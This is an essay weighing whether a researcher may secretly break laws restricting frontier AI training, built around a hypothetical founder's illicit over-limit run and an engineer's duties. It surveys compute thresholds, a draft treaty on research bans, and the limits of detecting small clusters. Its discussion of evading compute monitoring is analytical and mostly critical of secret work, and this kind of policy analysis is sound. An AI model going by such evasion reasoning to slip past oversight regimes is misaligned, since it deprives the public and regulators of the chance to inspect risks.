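# May an AI Researcher Break the Law to Continue Restricted Research, and What Does an Engineer on the Project Owe?

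## What restricted AI research is, and an example

Restricted AI research is research that a law, licence condition or other binding rule forbids or allows only under supervision. Such rules are usually meant to protect people outside the laboratory from weapons made with AI's help, attacks on computer systems or, in the gravest case, an AI system that its makers cannot control. Most proposed rules cover frontier research, the work that makes the most capable general-purpose systems more capable. Many specifically target superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at practically every mental task.

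Rules like these can put researchers and engineers in a hard position. A researcher may think a rule is much too strict and wonder whether to continue the work anyway, perhaps in secret. An engineer may discover that her work supports such a project, and that someone obtained its money, chips or data unlawfully. What each should do depends partly on what the law forbids, which is fairly little as of December 2026.

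### How a law can restrict research

The bluntest method is a ban. Legislators can forbid anyone to build a certain kind of system or to carry out a training run above a certain size. In training, computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until its output improves. The standard measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) FLOP.

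Under a licensing rule, an act is lawful only for people who hold a licence and keep to its terms, so two laboratories can do identical work and only one of them breaks the law. Export controls restrict who may receive goods or technology, and they affect research more than their name suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists several American examples. Under the "deemed exports" rule, an American laboratory needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, because the law treats the sharing as an export. Until 1996, the United States used its arms-traffic regulations to hold back private work on cryptography.

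Other rules restrict data and knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even a private citizen who worked it out independently. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets federal agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. Privacy law limits the personal data that a laboratory may train on. A regulator could also control access to finished systems, for instance by ordering a company to take a model off the internet.

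Forbidding research is an old idea, and AI would not be the first field restricted in this way. Scher and colleagues conclude only that earlier controls show governments can set up such a regime, not that it would work for AI.

### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking companies to voluntarily give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

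The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. Officials therefore cannot use it to create a licence, but Congress remains free to create one. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the clause more broadly, listing an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing among the order's main features. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless refers to a de facto licensing system, and notes that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. A company may find it hard to resist pressure to accept a voluntary review, but it breaks no law by declining.

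The binding American rules concern chip exports and safety disclosure. Export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment cover dozens of countries, and prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips in violation of them. California's 2025 frontier AI statute requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they may train.

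Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee the field, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above 10^25 operations until the department had its staff and safety rules. After that pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad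 range of tasks, so an AI that only equalled a competent person at most things could qualify.

The penalties would apply to both founders and employees. Decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the bill would forbid funding superintelligence, and that employees who make no decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Both versions of the bill are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. The president could veto either one.

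The European Union's general AI statute, the AI Act of 2024, largely exempts research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The prohibitions in Article 5, such as the one on social scoring, apply to selling, deploying and using a system, so studying one is lawful.

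The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. These duties fall on companies that bring models to market. The limits of the exemption are unclear, because the duty to notify starts once a provider knows that training will pass the threshold, which can be well before release. A laboratory that trained a large model purely for study and never released it would have a good case that the Act does not apply to it, but it would still have to obey EU data-protection law.

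China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, also apply to services. Providers must use lawful training data, and those whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. China also controls the export of some AI techniques. Its trial rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, come closer to restricting research itself. After an institution's own committee approves certain sensitive projects, including some highly autonomous decision systems, outside experts must review them again. These rules do not limit how capable a model may be.

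No country appears to ban frontier AI research as such. Bills to ban superintelligence exist in the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, September 2026). The nearest thing to a ban in force is an ordinance against superintelligence that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed in November, perhaps the first by any city. It met a sceptical reception, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, concedes that nobody can enforce it at present, since experts disagree about where superintelligence begins. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Rollo replies that enforcement was never really the point, because if hundreds of cities passed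 such a law, higher legislatures would have to take the matter seriously.

Cate has a point about definitions. A researcher cannot obey a prohibition, or knowingly defy it, unless she can tell whether it covers her work. A numerical threshold is attractive because it gives her a way to tell.

### The most detailed proposal for a ban

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement that relies on numerical limits. It is a model treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though they say the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft shows, article by article, what a serious ban would require of researchers.

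Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an official list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would also control chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip with a rated peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic 40% of their peak, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who wanted to break the training limit in a reasonable time would first have to break the chip limit.

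Limits on computing alone would not stay effective for long, because researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take little more than 10^23 in two years, and eventually an ordinary home computer could train it. Article VIII therefore restricts research directly. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains allowed as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

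A technical body would sort restricted research into *controlled* research, which could continue under monitoring, and *prohibited* research, which could not continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a follow-up paper on enforcement, uses "restricted research" for the prohibited class only. The wider sense is more useful for a moral inquiry, since people can defy supervision as well as a ban. The fourth paragraph of Article VIII extends the restrictions beyond the researchers by forbidding states to assist prohibited research, whether by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled chips.

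These duties fall on states, and individuals would be bound by the national laws that implement them. Article IX requires each state to impose penalties that deter, which Scher thinks could plausibly include prison. Claiming good intentions would not help much, because under Article II the authorities would assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence.

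Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because companies and individuals tend to obey the law and investors avoid crime. The figure is speculative, as he says. The remaining research would be hard to stop. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s supply, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors could hope to catch large projects, but the ban on small ones would depend heavily on the consciences of the people able to break it.

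### Wise, binding, or open to secret breach

Going from "this law is a mistake" to "I may ignore it" requires an argument. Going from there to "I may ignore it and tell no one" requires another, though it is easy to make both steps without one.

Reasonable people will disagree about whether a restriction is wise, because that depends on its consequences. Scher and colleagues themselves call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and describe their thresholds as best guesses. They set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A careful, well-informed researcher could think 10^24 is ten times too low.

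Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021), in *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, give such a researcher some support. They defend open science and would rather regulate what people do with a technology than what they may investigate. But they also discuss the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer early on, when no one understands its effects well enough to know where to steer it. Supporters of a training ban think AI is a severe case because regulators have to control every use of a dangerous model once it exists, so they want regulators to act before the training run.

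A person might reasonably think that a law is foolish and that she must still obey it. People often have a duty to obey rules they would have voted against; a driver who finds the posted speed limit too cautious does not get to choose her own. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga hold that politics should be the final arbiter of how and when people pursue scientific developments. If they are right, a researcher's low opinion of a law does not remove her duty to obey it. Their claim leaves open what follows when the decision is very bad or the procedure behind it is corrupt.

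A researcher who concludes that the law does not bind her still has to decide whether to break it openly or secretly. Civil disobedience is an open, conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. For example, she could announce the forbidden experiment, carry it out and face the court. Conscientious evasion is breaking a law covertly on moral grounds. Secret work is restricted research that people carry on unlawfully and hide from the authorities and the public. It is conscientious evasion if they do it on moral grounds, and plain lawbreaking otherwise. An argument that justifies open defiance does not automatically justify secret work, because hiding the work also takes away other people's chance to object, inspect or prepare.

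### The case of Mara

Suppose a country bans by law unlicensed training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The founder of a small AI company applies for a licence, and the regulator refuses. The founder sincerely believes that the limit is too strict and that the model would do a great deal of good, so he or she secretly starts the run anyway. The run will take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the legal limit and about what DeepSeek-V3 took. It would break the draft agreement but fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the American bill.

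The company trains on chips with the capacity of 512 H100s, worth about $16 million at 2025 prices. A front company bought them with money from a donor whose identity the founder hides. These are illicit resources, meaning money, chips or data obtained by crime, deception or in breach of a legal restriction.

Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they do useful work at 40% of their peak rate. The speed of the run is then

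512 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 2.03 × 10^17 FLOP per second,

or about 1.75 × 10^22 per day. Dividing the totals by that daily rate gives the calendar:

| Time since the start | Computation so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| About 14 hours | 10^22 FLOP | The run passes the level at which the draft agreement would have required prior approval |
| About day 57 | 10^24 FLOP | The run passes the statutory limit |
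| Day 60 | 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP | Mara learns the truth |
| About day 171 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | The run ends |

Mara, an engineer, built the data pipeline, the software that gathers and cleans text and feeds it to the model for training. She believed that the company had its licence. On day 60 she learns that it has none, that the training run is already over the limit, and how the founder got the chips.

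The founder planned the breach from the first day, but the computation did not pass the limit until day 57, after Mara had built the pipeline. She did nothing knowingly wrong. On day 60 the pipeline is still running, with about 65% of the computation and 111 days to go, and anything she does from now on to keep it running, she does knowing about the breach. It was partly luck that she found out too late to try to prevent it. If the chips had managed only 30% of their peak, the run would not have reached the limit until about day 76.

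If she stays and keeps the pipeline working, she risks complicity, which is moral or legal responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. She could decline to do any more work. This would be conscientious refusal, which means turning down, on moral grounds, what an order, a contract or a law demands. She would then do no work on the remaining 111 days of training, but the run might continue, since a working pipeline can keep feeding data without her. Or she could turn to whistleblowing, which means disclosing the wrongdoing, as an insider, to someone able to act on it. Her legal protection would depend on where she lives and whom she tells.

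## The case for breaking a research restriction

Mara's founder could argue that the regulator made a mistake, but could also defend the secret run on other grounds. People have argued that nobody owes the state obedience as such, that delay costs lives, that inquiry is a right, and that bad rules often change only after somebody breaks them. These arguments do not depend on one another, so refuting one does not refute the others.

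### No general duty to obey the law

Philosophical anarchists think the most obvious objection to the founder, that the run is illegal, has no moral force on its own. They hold that no existing state has a right to its citizens' obedience, though many would keep the state because it is useful.

In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons defines the disputed idea of political obligation as a duty that would bind nearly every citizen of a decent state to obey a law because it is valid law, whatever it required. The duty not to murder does not count, since murder would be wrong without a statute. But nobody had a reason to stop at exactly 10^24 FLOP until a legislature picked that limit, so if a law's validity does not itself create a duty to obey, neither does the legislature's choice of that number.

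Wolff (1970) argues in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* that there appears to be no state whose subjects have a moral obligation to obey its commands. He defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and obeying someone as doing a thing *because* that person said so. He holds that everyone who can choose and reason has a standing obligation to take responsibility for her actions, which means working out for herself what is right and making the final decision. She may listen to a legislature as she would to a friend, but if she lets its command settle the matter, she gives up her autonomy and is still responsible for what she does.

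Simmons instead examines the reasons offered for a duty to obey. Several appear in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison because Athens raised him as a parent would and gave him benefits, and because he agreed to obey by choosing to stay. In *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (Wellman and Simmons, 2005), his debate with Wellman, Simmons argues that all such reasons fail. He also rejects a feeling of obligation as evidence, because people have felt obligated to do all sorts of things, as when wives thought they owed their husbands a lifetime of service.

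Michael Huemer argues from ordinary moral judgments that the state must meet the same moral standards as a private person. In his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *The Problem of Authority*, a man named Sam raises money for his poor nephews and nieces by demanding it from his neighbours and locking up anyone who refuses. Nearly everyone condemns Sam, and Huemer finds no good reason why a government is entitled to behave the same way. He never signed a social contract, and he compares the claim that people accept one by living where they do to a racketeer's claim that his victims agreed to pay by staying in their homes. Voting doesn't entitle a government to do this either, because five friends who outvote three still may not rob you. Huemer also thinks it is generally good to disobey unjust laws, whether covertly or openly, according to a reader who discussed his book on Econlib (2013).

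Even if all three philosophers are right, the founder has shown only that the legislature's say-so creates no duty, and the duty not to endanger other people never came from the legislature. Wolff imagines himself on a sinking ship whose captain is giving orders for the lifeboats. He would do as the captain says, because disobedience would add to the confusion and do general harm, and he would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else did. A cap on training runs can work the same way. If each laboratory holds back on the understanding that the others will, one that secretly goes ahead damages an arrangement that protects them all.

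Huemer's test supports the founder less than it seems to. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in Cato Unbound, Huemer allows a passenger to force others at gunpoint to bail out a sinking lifeboat, but not to make them pray to Poseidon. The passenger must have a well-justified plan for averting the disaster and good reason to expect benefits much larger than the harms. If a private person could rightly stop a neighbour from running an experiment with a real chance of killing the whole street, so could a state. The founder is also a private person, and has no more right than Sam to impose a burden on the neighbours for a good cause.

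The founder's best reply is that this run endangers nobody. It would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024 without causing a catastrophe, so perhaps the limit really is as pointless as an order to pray to Poseidon. If so, much of the moral case against the founder fails. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to what a run will produce. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the same run in December 2026 could achieve roughly what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. The founder may know the company's methods well enough to rule out a dangerous result, but everyone else would have to take the founder's word for it, and the founder can't give them that assurance while keeping the project secret.

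Christopher Heath Wellman, Simmons's opponent in the debate, thinks people have a duty to obey the law as their fair share of the common task of rescuing compatriots from the dangers of life without a state. Simmons rejects this as a general account. Even so, obeying a rule against dangerous research is more like rescue than obeying most laws is, because the rule is meant to keep other people out of danger and a researcher can usually comply without great sacrifice.

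The founder also has to think about colleagues. The reader on Econlib objected to Huemer that anyone caught breaking a law may bring trouble on everyone who deals with them. The founder exposed Mara to that risk without telling her. Simmons's practical advice, quoted in course notes from De Anza College, is to weigh all the reasons that bear on the particular case, so the founder has to do more than conclude that the state has no authority.

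### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, people who could have been cured will die during each month that a restriction delays it, and a researcher who breaks the restriction might save some of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) estimates the harm caused by waiting.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence for decades, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

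(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%.

That sum compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Write m₀ for the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ for the risk of catastrophe today and r for the rate at which research lowers it. The best time to wait, in years, is

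t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. With a starting risk of 5%, the formula favours launching at once. With 20% it gives a wait of about eight months, and with 50% a little over nine years. In both cases where waiting pays, the wait ends when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. After that, the safety gained by waiting is worth less than the lives lost to ordinary causes.

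Bostrom then finds that caring less about the distant future or being averse to risk lengthens many of the waits, while giving priority to the worst off shortens them. He often favours moving fast towards the capability, then pausing before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can test the actual system.

A 19% chance of killing everyone is an extraordinary risk to accept. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper's online version, one reader complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that a view confined to existing people's interests may be one component of a more plausible ethics, and so is worth working out separately. That is fair, but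 the omitted components could reverse the answer, because anyone who cares about future generations will count extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of the people now alive.

Someone who accepts the arithmetic has an argument for speed, but not yet one for breaking the law. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the timing. He also lists work going underground or moving to less scrupulous people among the harms that a bad pause might cause.

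A founder who wants to use the argument has to compare the breach with the lawful alternatives, such as reapplying for the licence or campaigning for a higher limit. Let d be the number of days by which the breach brings forward a successful superintelligence, and e the extra chance of universal death that it creates. If only the lives of the 8.3 billion people now alive count, the breach does more good than harm if

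170,000 × d > 8.3 billion × e.

Gaining a day would justify an added risk of about one in 49,000, and gaining 30 days about one in 1,600. Both figures overstate the risk the founder could justify, because they assume that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived.

Mara's founder is training a model of a size that other companies reached in 2024. It is hard to believe that this will bring superintelligence forward by even a day, and nobody knows how to measure an added risk of one in 49,000. The founder could make a smaller claim, such as that the model will speed up the search for a particular drug. Then only the deaths that drug would prevent are relevant, not all 170,000 deaths a day.

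The people who would gain most from haste are not always those who would lose most. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. One founder acting in secret would decide this for all of them. When several groups can act alone, the most optimistic is likely to go first (the unilateralist's curse).

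### The right to inquire

A right to inquire, unlike the argument from delay, would hold even if the model turned out to be useless. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". A researcher could therefore say that an excessive ban is bad policy and also wrongs her.

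The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) is the official interpretation of these provisions. Freedom of research includes protection from undue influence on a researcher's judgment, and the freedom to choose aims and methods and to cooperate with colleagues abroad. States may restrict this freedom, but a restriction must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the right. It must also be proportionate, which means that the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve a legitimate aim, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. States must meet a strict burden of justification for any limit on the *content* of research.

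Some AI restrictions would pass these tests more easily than others. A cap on training runs looks mainly like a limit on process, since it restricts how much computation researchers may use but not which questions they may ask. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that limits on process can be necessary, particularly to protect people involved in the research, by which it meant research subjects. Extending that protection to members of the public whom a dangerous system would affect seems reasonable, but the Committee does not explicitly do so. The draft treaty's restrictions on studying, teaching and publishing better training methods are limits on content, and a government would need very good evidence to justify them.

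A researcher could also argue that a flat ban above 10^24 FLOP is not the least restrictive measure if supervised runs would be just as safe. This is a good argument to take to a court or a legislature. An American researcher would need another legal basis for it, because the United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. The Committee requires the state to justify its restrictions, but it does not authorise each researcher to decide that the state has failed to do so and continue the research.

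A defender of the founder will answer that people have moral rights even when courts don't recognize them. This argument is strongest for the research that endangers others least. Someone who reads a banned book at home wrongs nobody, and some AI research is equally harmless. But hardly anyone thinks that freedom of inquiry entitles a virologist to grow smallpox in a flat, where she would endanger her neighbours however good her scientific question was.

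Secrecy weakens the case further. The Committee reads Article 15 as giving every person a right to take part in scientific progress *and in decisions concerning its direction*, and it wants information about the risks to be accessible to all. It also adopts a definition of science from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, that includes validating results through shared findings and peer review. A founder who hides a training run claims one part of the right while denying other people another part. The same freedom lets researchers withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience, but Mara could not do so for 60 days because nobody had told her what the project was.

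### Breaking rules to improve them

Some bad rules last for decades because the people who would benefit from a change do not know what they are missing. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, thinks that innovators can bring about change by ignoring such rules. In Technology Liberation Front's *Evasive Entrepreneurialism and Technological Civil Disobedience* (2018), he defines technological civil disobedience as using technology to refuse to obey laws that people find offensive, confusing, expensive or "perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". He claims that it gives people useful and sometimes life-saving products, lets them live as they choose and provides a continuing check on governments. He adds that stricter rules can drive more people to evade them.

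His best-known examples are Uber and Airbnb. He writes in Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* that economists had argued for freer taxi and hotel markets for decades with very little progress. Then the two companies started operating, customers liked the result, and regulators had to negotiate. Law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call such companies regulatory entrepreneurs because changing the law is part of their business. These companies operate in legal gray areas or break the law until they can change it. Their tactics include growing too big to ban and getting customers to lobby for them.

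Thierer's definition is weak because irritation is enough to satisfy it, whereas John Rawls and others understand civil disobedience as a public act of conscience. In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, a reply to Pollman and Barry, Wu (2017) draws the distinction that Thierer misses. He separates undignified law avoidance, which escapes burdens that other people carry and is morally not much different from tax evasion, from the kind that people have come to see as dignified and justified, like the disobedience of the civil rights era. Wu agrees with Thierer that somebody has to prompt a second look at a law. But he thinks the authorities must also enforce the old law, sometimes vigorously, so that the public can argue about whether its purposes still matter. A training run that stays hidden cannot start that argument or change the law, because officials never learn of the breach.

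It is also worth checking how closely the usual examples resemble dangerous AI research.

| Example | Could the authorities see it? | Could they reverse it? | Who bore the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride sharing | Mostly | They could suspend the service, but not undo injuries or lost livelihoods | Passengers, drivers, other road users and taxi owners |
| Home genetic tests | Yes | They could stop sales, but not undo a needless operation | Mainly customers |
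| Security research | Often only afterwards | Owners could usually fix a flaw, but nobody could recall leaked details | Owners and users of the system |
| Secretly training a dangerous model | No | They could delete it if they found it in time, but perhaps not after it spread | Potentially everyone |

Ride sharing was less open than its admirers suggest. In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were investigating it and show them cars that did not exist. Greyball resembles secret research more than anything in Thierer's essay does, but it does not support his argument, because regulators cannot learn from a service hidden from them.

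Home genetic tests fit Thierer's argument better. The company 23andMe openly sold health reports based on saliva samples until the US Food and Drug Administration told it to stop in November 2013. The agency worried, among other things, that a false result for breast-cancer risk could lead a healthy woman to have surgery. The company withdrew the reports for new customers, and the agency later authorised some of them. Perhaps the original rule was too cautious. Still, the breach gave regulators a product they could see, stop and evaluate, and most of the people at risk had chosen to buy it. Thierer accepts that some technologies may need new policies for worst-case outcomes, and he would keep preemptive restrictions as a last resort. A ban on AI research is preemptive, but its supporters say the research is a case where that last resort is justified.

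### The example of security research

The founder can learn more from security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's computer systems. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. For years some lawyers and courts read it so broadly that breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime. Researchers who looked for vulnerabilities or tested websites for discrimination often had to break such terms. Some got legal help, some defied the companies publicly, some worked quietly, and some ignored the law. Their defenders say they were right to rely on professional norms and their own judgment of what would do harm.

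US law has become more favourable to researchers who break rules on computer use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination, a federal judge held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make it a crime to break terms of service. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research carried out in a way designed to avoid harm.

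This record shows that technical experts can recognize a bad law when legislators and prosecutors do not, and that useful work may sometimes need to stay secret for a while. But a security researcher usually looks for a dangerous flaw that already exists in somebody's product, and she may wait to publish it until the owner has fixed it. Mara's founder is making a new system that might be dangerous and hiding it from the people who could check it. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, members may break a rule for compelling ethical reasons, but they should consider existing channels first and accept responsibility for what they do.

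The analogy fits people who study AI systems much better than people who secretly build them. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms of service to test whether it discriminates against job applicants is doing almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do.

### Abusive enforcement

The anti-hacking law also shows how people can misuse a broad prohibition. A plagiarism-checking company brought a claim under it against a high-school student who had submitted a paper with a password meant for a college course. Companies threatened researchers whose findings might embarrass them, and some of the researchers fell silent.

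A ban on AI research could let a government prosecute a critic's laboratory and overlook a supporter's, if the ban defined superintelligence as loosely as the American bill does or included a presumption about developers' aims like the draft treaty's. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause may require a control apparatus strong enough to push society toward totalitarianism. He adds that a national security exemption could move AI work from civilians to the military, where there is less transparency and democratic oversight.

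These are good reasons to demand narrow definitions, published licensing criteria and appeals to an independent court before anyone passes a ban. If officials used the ban to persecute people, a researcher could have good reason to hide herself, her colleagues or a harmless line of work, and this conclusion does not depend on anarchism. Her case for hiding a dangerous experiment would be much weaker, because the officials' corruption would not make the experiment any safer. Mara's founder cannot claim persecution, because he or she has only had one licence application refused.

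## The case against secret work, even when the law is too strict

Suppose the founder is right that 10^24 FLOP is too low a limit. Someone can accept that and still object to the hidden run, by arguing as follows:

1. A law can bind people who correctly think it mistaken.
2. A person with good enough reason to break a law should normally break it openly.
3. Secret disobedience can nevertheless be right when it protects people from a serious wrong, puts little risk on anyone who has not agreed to it, and keeps information from those who would use it to commit the wrong.
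4. A hidden training run does not fit that description.
5. So the founder should not continue in secret, even if the limit is too strict.

Simmons and Huemer would deny that a law binds anyone merely because it is the law. They would still have to answer the claims about secrecy. Those claims concern what the founder owes other people, and they don't depend on a duty to obey the state.

### How a mistaken law can bind

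The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice but have to live under the same laws. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he asks how they can treat one another as equals in a way that each of them can see. His answer is to give everyone an equal say in making the law, within a framework of basic liberal rights and a minimum income. A citizen who ignores the result because she disagrees with it gives her own judgement more weight than anyone else's. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that on this view citizens must obey even some laws that rest on a mistaken idea of equality. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it depends on who made the law and how they made it, rather than on what it requires.

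People's beliefs about important matters tend to favour their own interests, so a group that imposes its beliefs on everyone else will probably neglect other people's interests, even if its members are honest. The founder's company, donor and months of work all depend on the view that the limit is too strict.

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), Jason Brennan objects to Christiano's claim that someone who disobeys a democratic law is treating himself "like a god or the others like children". The objection has some merit, because a person can believe that she knows more than her neighbours without insulting them, and the founder surely knows more than most voters about training AI models. But the legislature also had to decide how much danger people should accept for the sake of progress, and knowing how to train a model does not make anyone an expert on that.

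Christiano argues that a democratic legislature has authority because it treats people publicly as equals, so it loses that authority when it knowingly violates the core of their democratic or liberal rights. Even a law that barred just one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would not bind anyone, though the rest of the legal system would stay in force. A cap on computation does not violate these rights, since it applies to everyone and leaves the founder free to vote, publish and organise against it. A ban on teaching better training methods would come closer to violating them, because they include freedom of expression.

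Christiano also limits democratic authority where a minority that keeps losing votes, such as an indigenous people, falls below some minimum standard. Ten asks why grave injustice to other vulnerable groups, such as migrants or criminals who receive excessive sentences, should not limit it too. One could extend his question to patients with a fatal disease that the forbidden research might cure. That would be a serious argument for a medical exemption, but it would give much weaker support to a founder who merely hopes that a large model will do good.

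According to the fair-play argument, when people limit their own freedom under a scheme that benefits them all, anyone who takes the benefit but rejects the limit treats the others unfairly. This argument does not depend on voting. H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle in 1955, and Dagger uses fair play in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* to defend the link between authority and a duty to obey. A founder who secretly exceeds a cap on training runs is still protected by other laboratories' restraint and also gets a head start on them.

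Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people cannot put you in their debt by giving you benefits you never asked for. If your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns running it for a day, you do not owe them a day because you enjoyed listening from your window. That may be right, but the founder, unlike the listener, actively takes the benefit, which is a lead over rivals that exists only because they obey the law. The founder also applied for a licence and, if the regulator had granted it, would presumably have expected other companies to respect the system.

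In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls thinks only the more favoured members of society are likely to have a clear political obligation based on fairness, because they find it easier to win office and take advantage of the political system. A founder who can obtain $16 million of chips is probably one of them.

Under Joseph Raz's test, an authority normally has a justified claim over someone if following its directives would help her comply with the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. The test doesn't depend on votes or fairness, and a rule can pass it even if the rule usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose there are 1,000 proposed training runs, 10 of them dangerous. A skilled founder, judging each one separately, stops nine of the dangerous runs and none of the safe ones. A strict limit stops all 10 dangerous runs but also 495 of the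 990 safe ones. The limit makes 495 mistakes to the founder's one, but it is still the better guide if a single dangerous run would do more harm than 495 safe runs would do good.

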